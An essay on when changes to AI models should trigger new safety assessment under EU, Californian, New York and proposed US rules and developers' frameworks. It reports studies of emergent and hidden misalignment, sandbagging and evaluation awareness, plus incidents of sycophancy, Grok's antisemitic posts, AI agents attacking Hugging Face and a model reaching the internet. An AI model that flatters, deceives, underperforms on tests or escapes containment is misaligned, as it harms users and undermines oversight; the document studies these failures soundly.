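Developers of the most capable models can show that they meet their duties by following the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers who follow its safety and security chapter send the AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. This report is the closest equivalent in EU law to a safety analysis of a frontier model.

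The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. Under the Code, this can happen, for example, when further training, new tools or more computing time per answer change what the model can do, when people use the model differently, or when a serious incident occurs. If a deliberate change to the model calls for an update, the developer must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

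The list of examples includes progress in testing. If better evaluation methods appear, or new findings cast doubt on the old tests, the developer may have to reconsider its report even though the model is the same. The nuclear rule's control of methods mainly guards against a switch to a more favourable method, whereas the Code focuses on developers who keep an outdated test and has much less on those who switch to a more flattering one. A good rule would cover both dangers.

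Some models qualify for lighter treatment as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, the developer must show three things:

- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- It knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

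If the model passes, the developer can, for example, skip the independent evaluation that the Code otherwise calls for. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared, and the developer must know enough about how it works.

This part of the Code is the most like 10 CFR 50.59, because it compares a new model with one whose risks somebody has already accepted. It also considers new kinds of harm separately from scores, as the nuclear criteria do with new kinds of accident. Its weakness is that the developer makes the comparison and chooses the benchmarks. A low score shows safety only if the benchmark would have revealed the danger, and a light-weight benchmark is likely to miss an unfamiliar danger. Accepting older models as references because of their release date is also lenient, since it assumes a model is safe enough if nothing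 has yet happened that was bad enough to change anyone's mind.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

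The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if the developer does not follow its framework. This approach avoids a crude threshold like the EU's, which is based on a share of compute, but it lets developers choose a threshold that suits them. The main check on that choice is that the framework is public.

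Under SB 53, making a model available to outsiders is not deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore run a limited trial with outside testers before it publishes the report. Unlike Article 60, SB 53 does not require approval, a time limit or consent for such a trial. Use by the developer's own staff is not deployment either, but large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use.

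New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators later replaced it with a text that is close to California's and requires large developers to publish a similar report for a new or substantially modified model. Neither state approves models before release or prescribes how to evaluate them.

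### Proposals for approval before release

Congress has three major proposals before it, none of which has become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up evaluations of frontier models and allow a new regulator in the Commerce Department to block dangerous ones, but they differ on what a developer must do before release:

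- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would begin only after 18 months.

The definition of a modified model matters much more under a rule that requires approval before release than it does in California. If every update counted as a new release, the regulator would have to review many minor changes, but if no update did, a developer could get a modest model approved and then make it far more capable without further approval.

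In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders and a government power to stop risky training. He also suggests that a developer with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This would regulate a change that none of the release rules cover, since the developer might never offer that model to the public. Such a law would bind Anthropic, though Anthropic could afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival.

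### Choosing the technique that avoids the rule

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks for ways companies could follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. For example, a deployer (an organisation that uses a provider's system) takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and estimates of the cost of compliance run as high as €400,000. To avoid this, the deployer might steer the model with written instructions and a few examples, which the paper calls prompt-tuning, instead of fine-tuning it. The system might end up behaving the same way, but the deployer could argue that it had not really changed it.

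Yew and colleagues present this as a possibility, not as something they have seen deployers do. They acknowledge that little avoidance of the Act has been documented so far, partly because the law is new. The argument looks weak against the wording of Article 3(23), which covers any change to the system, whatever the technique, and applies a test based on the change's effect. The argument would mostly help a deployer that nobody examines closely. Relying on prompts works much better under the compute guideline for general-purpose models, because writing a prompt takes no training compute and so can never bring a company to the one-third threshold.

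They describe other ways to stay below a threshold. A developer could train a small model to imitate a large one and get similar performance with less compute, or spread training over so many devices that nobody can measure the total. It could also report only the benchmarks on which its model looks weak, or train the model to do badly on purpose. In earlier research that they cite, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and Claude performed at a chosen level on a test when the prompt contained a password. A provider could also define its system's intended purpose very narrowly, so that customers who use the system for anything else take over the provider's duties.

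The last of these has become slightly less attractive since the 2026 amendment. When a customer becomes the new provider, the original provider must now share technical documentation and known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Choosing a technique because it carries fewer legal duties can be legitimate, just as it can be when a nuclear licensee redesigns a proposal to avoid needing a license amendment. A prompt is easier to inspect than retrained weights, and a deployer can restore the old prompt in seconds. The law should treat the choice as abuse only if it removes the review and leaves the risk unchanged.

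Yew and colleagues recommend risk assessments by independent third parties and more precise technical standards, including rules on how to count compute and which benchmarks to use. Standards would help most with compute, where the dispute is about measurement. Independent assessors could examine how the system's behaviour has changed, regardless of how the deployer changed it, but the Act limits their role for now because few have enough experience.

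A more direct remedy would be to run the same tests before and after any change, including a new prompt, and to base the duty to reassess on the difference in results. Prompt-tuning would then lose its advantage over fine-tuning. The duty would also depend on which tests are used, so a regulator would have to stop companies from changing the tests along with the system.

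## How well can the effects of a change to an AI model be foreseen?

Running the same tests before and after a change helps only if the tests can reveal what the change did. Engineers who replace a pump can usually name the parts of the plant it might affect. But an AI developer who trains a model further adjusts a very large number of weights at once, and nobody can work out from the weights how the model will behave. The developer can test the new version, but a model that answers questions on any subject can behave in far more ways than anyone can test.

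### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, with no explanation. As the researchers expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code, more than 80 per cent of the time on new programming tasks. But it also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband.

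The researchers first reported this in February 2025. They called it emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly across unrelated subjects. To measure it, they asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and had another AI model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent.

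They compared this model with others that they had trained in slightly different ways:

- on secure code
- on examples of complying with harmful requests
- on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a class.

None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. The comparison with the teaching examples is the most informative, because the code is the same and only the stated reason for writing it differs. The researchers therefore suspect that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than their content. A reviewer comparing the two data sets would be unlikely to have predicted that saying the code was for a class could determine whether the model recommends murder.

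Content that looks harmless can have the same effect. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a fresh copy on the sequences with the instruction removed. The data contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but no advice or opinions. This copy became misaligned too, most strongly when the questions had the same format as the training data.

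### How far the effect spreads

The figure of 20 per cent depends on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers, and that the rate was only 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three did so once, and the other seven never did.

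They also found that misalignment appeared late in training. By step 8 of about 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the task but was not yet measurably misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Betley and colleagues, who studied a different model, had concluded that stopping early was not a simple solution because the skill and the misalignment did not separate cleanly. Both may be right about the models they tested. Even where stopping early works, a developer can do it in time only if it is already testing for the right problem.

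Insecure code also seems to be a relatively weak trigger of misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became misaligned, whether they were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27 to 35 per cent after training on medical, financial and sports data.

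Most of these experiments used bad examples written by another AI model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also tried incorrect answers written by people (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). These answers caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When the researchers trained a model on real programming tasks in a way that taught it to cheat, it did not become broadly misaligned, but it deceived users and undermined oversight more often. A company that fine-tunes a model on sound data therefore faces less risk than the 50 per cent figure suggests.

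Two models can also behave badly at the same overall rate but in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate differed greatly in how often they showed each kind. A developer that compared only the overall rate before and after an update could miss a change that made the model less abusive and more deceptive.

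### Repairs that hide the problem

Further training can appear to remove emergent misalignment while leaving some of it in place. Wang and colleagues found that training on only 200 harmless examples completely removed it from a model trained on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on up to 10,000 harmless examples. The models gave good answers to the usual questions, but some gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure training data.

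Mixing the bad data with good data has a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user just complained of boredom, but it did so 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on insecure code with an educational purpose had seemed harmless in the original experiments. In a later experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on those examples became significantly misaligned when questions contained cues similar to those in the examples, so one of the original comparisons was less clear-cut than it had seemed.

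A developer that repaired a model and reran its old tests would honestly record a pass. The repairs were still worth making, because they removed the bad behaviour from most conversations and often made it rarer even when the cue was present. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial. However, real training data is more likely to contain a few bad examples among many good ones than to be entirely bad, and the mixed data produced the hidden version of the behaviour.

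### The same recipe, run again

Two training runs can differ even if the developer changes nothing on purpose, because the software uses random numbers to decide, for example, the order in which the model sees the data. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, call everything about a run except this chance element its recipe. They ran each of 36 recipes 59 times (2,124 runs) to train models that detect made-up answers from other AI systems. They counted a run as failed if the model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true answers and its accuracy on made-up ones, was below 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

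With one recipe, most runs reached about 97 per cent, but 12 of the 59 failed, several of them with scores close to chance. The average was 88 per cent, though the recipe almost never produced a model with that score. Another recipe did not fail once in 59 runs. On a related task, spotting made-up answers in dialogues, 20 of 29 runs of the same procedure failed.

Many AI safeguards are small fine-tuned classifiers of this kind, and it can be hard to notice when one has failed. If a detector never raises an alarm, its operator may conclude that there was nothing to detect. Published documentation rarely shows how likely such a failure is. Choi and colleagues examined 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The documentation for three of them gave results from more than one run, and none of the 300 had documentation that stated how often training fails.

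These were small models by current standards, the largest with 14 billion weights, and the failure rates may not carry over to frontier models. But chance also affected some larger models in the work on insecure code, where Llama-3.1-70B became significantly misaligned in one run and not in the other. A developer can deal with much of this variation between runs by testing the particular model it intends to release. The variation is a bigger problem for anyone who approves a training procedure in advance, as the FDA does in a predetermined change control plan, unless the developer tests every run against fixed criteria.

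### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in several ways but withdrew it within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company changed and how it tested the result.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

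Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version through four kinds of test:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No reported obstacle to release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
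| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. The company gave more weight to the good figures than to the testers' vague unease.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the model will then score better on a test based on their ratings.

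OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

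OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update" and had not announced it beforehand. Given that expectation, a screening process would probably have classed the update as minor too. The company later concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch. This fits a change to what a model is rewarded for, but it is too strong as a general rule, since it would also apply to correcting a spelling mistake.

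### Grok's old instructions

On July 8, 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X for hours, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI told members of Congress that an "unintended update" to the code connecting the model to X had caused the failure, according to a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. The update involved no training but had reactivated old instructions. The company said it had not changed the model's weights or its training data.

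Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, citing xAI's statement, that the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and was active for 16 hours. Staff noticed Grok's posts the next morning, when they were already public on X, and then ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the three they identified. Grok was to tell it like it is without fear of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. When a post contained hate speech, Grok replied with more of it.

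xAI says that it evaluates both the language model and the finished bot before a release. Those tests could not have shown the effect of instructions that nobody knew were active. Once staff knew about them, they could find the harmful lines by experiment, so a similar experiment beforehand would probably have exposed the problem. The outcome was fairly predictable for anyone who had seen the change, unlike the outcome of training on insecure code.

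The accident may not explain everything. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had deliberately told Grok over the July 4 weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Nobody outside the company can easily separate the effects of the two changes. In May 2025, xAI had already blamed an earlier incident, Grok's Holocaust denial, on an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change the prompts without review, according to lawmakers' questions published by Senator Hickenlooper's office.

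### Changes with predictable effects

Research on emergent misalignment also includes many changes that had the expected effect. Domingues and colleagues trained matching models on the prompts from 12 of their harmful data sets, paired with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training on good advice. However, Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5 per cent in one class of models.

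Researchers have also made some progress in predicting bad effects. Wang and colleagues split the activity inside a model into about 2 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. One feature, which they linked to a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in a misaligned model, the answers improved. They could sometimes tell from this feature that a training procedure would cause misalignment before the model's sampled answers showed it.

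Before fine-tuning a model, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded its internal activity as it processed the test questions. From these recordings, they could predict to some extent how well aligned its answers to the different questions would be after training. If this works for other models and data, a developer could learn in advance which subjects to test most carefully.

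All these predictions concern a failure that researchers had already discovered by accident. Developers can look for a toxic persona because someone first trained a model on insecure code and then asked it about ruling the world. The next unexpected side effect may involve a feature that nobody is monitoring. Nuclear engineers also have difficulty foreseeing new types of accident.

The most predictable change is probably a return to an earlier version. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it knew how that model had behaved with hundreds of millions of users.

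### Tests that models can recognise

A model might behave well in a test because it can tell that it is in one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often do this, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Their tool measures how easily models recognise a given test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it might be in a test.

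The same paper examined the internal activity of six models for signs that they distinguish tests from real use. Using only this activity, a simple statistical classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt with a score above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that if someone picks one test prompt and one real prompt at random, the classifier will rate the test prompt as more likely to be a test 70 per cent of the time.

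This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because test prompts often have a distinctive format, such as multiple choice, and the classifier may have picked up on that. A model can also recognise that a prompt looks like a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing safety behaviour as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

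When a developer compares two versions of a model, the greatest danger is that the update has made the model better at recognising tests. Its scores could then improve while its behaviour in use stayed the same or got worse. Measuring this ability before and after the update would at least show when to distrust the comparison.

### What a score depends on

Test results also depend on details unrelated to the change. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted like Python code, every model they had trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including some that had seemed safe when tested only in ordinary conversation.

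Scoring adds more uncertainty, because researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers. Schreiber and Goldstein gave 100 completions to two different judges and found only moderate agreement. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the misalignment rate for the same answers can shift substantially with a different judge or a different threshold for calling an answer misaligned. If a developer changes its judge between two versions of a model, it cannot tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the model. The nuclear rule on methods of evaluation guards against the same problem.

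A score may also measure the wrong thing. Bad training can make a model less competent in general, and an incompetent model gives some harmful advice without any hostile tendency. Domingues and colleagues therefore measure ability, coherence and refusals alongside misbehaviour. They also leave out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is expected to do so, and the unexpected effect is how it behaves on other subjects.

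Giving a model tools also creates situations that results from a chat window do not cover, even though the weights are the same. When a model suggests a wrong command in a chat window, the user may ignore it. If the developer lets the model run commands, the same mistake can delete a database, and the model then has to react to what it has done.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Even a perfect test gives limited assurance about rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* after a clean result, look for the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

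(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Choi and colleagues use the exact formula, which requires 59 clean runs to bound a failure rate at 5 per cent, while the approximation requires 60. To bound the rate at 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, they need 459.

A developer therefore needs about 300,000 failure-free conversations to bound a failure rate at 1 in 100,000. The table shows how many failures a week smaller failure-free samples could not rule out if 500 million people each sent a model one message a week. Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 answers from each model, and Domingues and colleagues' benchmark contains 3,202 items.

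| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 720 | 1 in 240 | 2.1 million |
| 3,202 | 1 in 1,070 | 470,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 |

The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But to pass reliably, a model must fail considerably less often than the limit. A model that fails on average once in 100,000 conversations has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300,000 without a failure, and one that fails once in a million has a 74 per cent chance. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer would need roughly 470,000 conversations in total to support the same claim.

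The trials must also be independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the model. Asking eight questions 100 times each gives 800 answers, but a sample of only eight for estimating what share of the kinds of question cause trouble. Even if those eight were chosen at random, the upper bound on that share would be 31 per cent, compared with about 0.4 per cent for 800 independent trials.

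The model trained on poisonous fish recipes shows how an unrepresentative sample of test questions can miss a problem. Suppose that one message in 1,000 mentioned fishing and that 8.7 per cent of the answers to those messages were misaligned. About 1 in 11,500 of all answers would then be misaligned, but a million test questions on other subjects would not reveal this. The rule doesn't work for deliberate misuse either, because someone looking for a weakness doesn't choose prompts at random.

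A large company can easily collect real conversations. One per cent of 500 million users is 5 million people, so a limited release could supply 300,000 conversations within hours. Judging them is harder, because at one minute each, people would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. An AI judge is faster, but if it misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. OpenAI's A/B test used real users but did not detect the sycophancy, because it measured what they liked.

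The results of these trials also apply only to the version tested. After an update, a developer can rely on them only if it has good reason to think that the update didn't change the behaviour in question. Engineers who fit a new bolt to a pump can give such a reason from the design, but the experiments with insecure code suggest that fine-tuning a model only on programming is not a good enough reason to assume that its other behaviour stayed the same.

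## How do AI developers decide that a change needs new testing?

A developer that updates its models every few weeks cannot collect hundreds of thousands of test conversations each time, so it has to decide when old results no longer hold. The largest developers address this in safety frameworks, which list the risks they track and the precautions they plan to take as models become more capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes what these frameworks share, including timetables for evaluation, conditions for halting development and procedures for revising the framework.

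Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the decision to test again largely to their own judgement. Anthropic used to rely partly on a number.

### Four times the effective compute

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that, from October 2024, the company required a comprehensive reassessment of a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute counts both more computation and better algorithms. A developer that used 2.5 times as much compute, with methods 1.6 times as efficient, would have reached the threshold, because 2.5 × 1.6 = 4.

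Unlike the European Commission's compute threshold, Anthropic's rule added improvements together, so a series of small steps would eventually trigger an assessment. But it still measured the effort put into a change more than the effect on the model. Training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code would hardly have counted toward an assessment, even though it made the model hostile.

Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six because teams were spending their time on frequent evaluations instead of running more thorough ones or improving their methods. In the same revision, it stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability. It argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, because nobody knew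 enough about evaluations to say how large the buffer should be. These arguments are reasonable, but the revision also left Anthropic free to change its evaluation methods, which the nuclear rule's eighth criterion restricts.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

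This argument explains why Anthropic no longer promises to pause, but it is a weaker reason for giving up a fixed trigger for testing, because such a trigger would burden a developer much less than a pause. In a more relevant passage of the policy, Anthropic states that it cannot give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

### What prompts an assessment now

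Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of using the old trigger. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

OpenAI sets out its rules in several documents. Its *Preparedness Framework*, issued in April 2025, bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

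| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| New public model | Separate analysis if significantly more capable than models already analysed | Evaluations before deployment |
| Further training, new tools or wider use | No separate trigger | New assessment and updated report if the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined |
| Changed safeguard | Noteworthy changes generally reported in the next risk report | No separate trigger |
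| Regular check | Risk report every three to six months | Decision every six months on whether to update the report for its most capable models |
| Use by staff | Published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risks of certain kinds | Safety review before staff use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
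| Changed evaluation method | No separate trigger | No separate trigger |

Anthropic's rule on internal use covers risks from misaligned models and from automated research. The 30-day period starts when Anthropic determines that a model already in use poses greater risks, so the analysis can appear after staff have started using the model. Anthropic also has a review process before internal deployment, which is covered in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

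OpenAI's governance framework covers internal deployment only when a model might get around oversight. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" conduct lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed, so the framework doesn't clearly require a test after an update such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

OpenAI is stricter than today's nuclear rule in one respect. It has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. American nuclear licensees had to reason in much the same way until 1999.

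Anthropic's rule on safeguards is closer to how nuclear licensees report minor changes. The company may depart from the precautions in a risk report if it tracks and reports noteworthy differences, and it commits to trying hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. But a company can report only the changes it knows about. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifier protection and revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

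### New tests for old ones

Neither company treats a new evaluation method as a change that needs review in itself, but the EU's Code lists better evaluation methods as one reason to reconsider a report. OpenAI's examples of changes that need review are further training, new uses or integrations, and serious incidents. Its general wording could cover the discovery that an old test was misleading, but an employee who relied on the examples might not think of it.

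Developers often have little choice but to replace a test. The August report found that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. A rule that made such tests hard to replace would keep developers using them after they had stopped being informative.

Anthropic built an automated system to search for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and compared its findings with those from an older method, bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The bounties ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026, and tested the classifiers meant to prevent help with biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to match or exceed the bounty hunters' combined findings, and it declared the goal complete on October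 6.

A developer has little to gain from dishonestly adopting a method that finds more flaws, because it makes the safeguards look worse. The danger of dishonesty is greater when a new test makes the model look safer, but the policy does not require a comparison in that case.

### From research to staff to the public

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems more tightly. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

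On August 7 OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra models might have reached the Critical level of capability for cyberattacks, and it extended monitoring to every use of the models with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company had organised its precautions around three stages by November. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in isolated environments. In internal deployment, staff use the models for practical work, and in external deployment, people outside the company use them. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The internal safety group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it.

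The review is necessary even if nobody has changed the model since the previous stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation because it is less certain how the model will behave. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, staff can then give a model access to more of the internet, the company's messages and code, and its internal infrastructure. Evidence that a model behaved well in isolation may therefore not cover what it can do with this wider access.

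OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new abilities emerge as models improve.

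### Can training be an experiment?

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Customers were not using that model, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the incident.

Under the nuclear definition, it does not matter that the model was still in training. The accidental internet access would not count as a change because OpenAI discovered it, as a plant operator might discover a corroded pipe, and did not choose it. If OpenAI had known about the access and carried on anyway, that would have counted as a change under the NRC staff's approach to known faults.

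Planned training is harder to classify. A run that makes a model slightly better at summarising documents, inside a well-tested system, is close to routine operation, but a run meant to produce a much more capable model is not, because any argument that the model will stay isolated depends on what it can do. Unlike a pump, which stays the same throughout a test, a model may become able to escape its restrictions partway through a run, even if the engineers follow the original plan exactly. So it makes sense to require a safety argument before continuing a run as well as before starting one.

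Developers train and test models constantly, so calling all training an experiment would make the term useless. It would be more practical to set limits based on the model's expected abilities and its access to other systems, and to review only the runs that might exceed them. OpenAI's current rule is broader. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. If most of these tasks are harmless, reviewers may get used to approving them.

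Internal use of an AI system can also count as an experiment, and it can affect people outside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies use these agents for practical work, so a research-ethics board looking for an intention to produce general knowledge might find none. The safety question is whether the company has analysed what an agent could do with its access.

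Tests of safeguards need the same scrutiny. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside their isolated environment. If a team succeeds, the test itself causes the breach that the isolation is meant to prevent. Never running these tests would leave OpenAI less safe, but it needs another barrier behind the one it is testing and a way to stop quickly. It can now halt a task's output within 35 seconds of an order.

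### Thresholds revised at a convenient time

Fortune (2025) reported on April 16, 2025, that OpenAI had stopped testing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. The company planned to restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and to watch for violations after release. On April 24, it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o.

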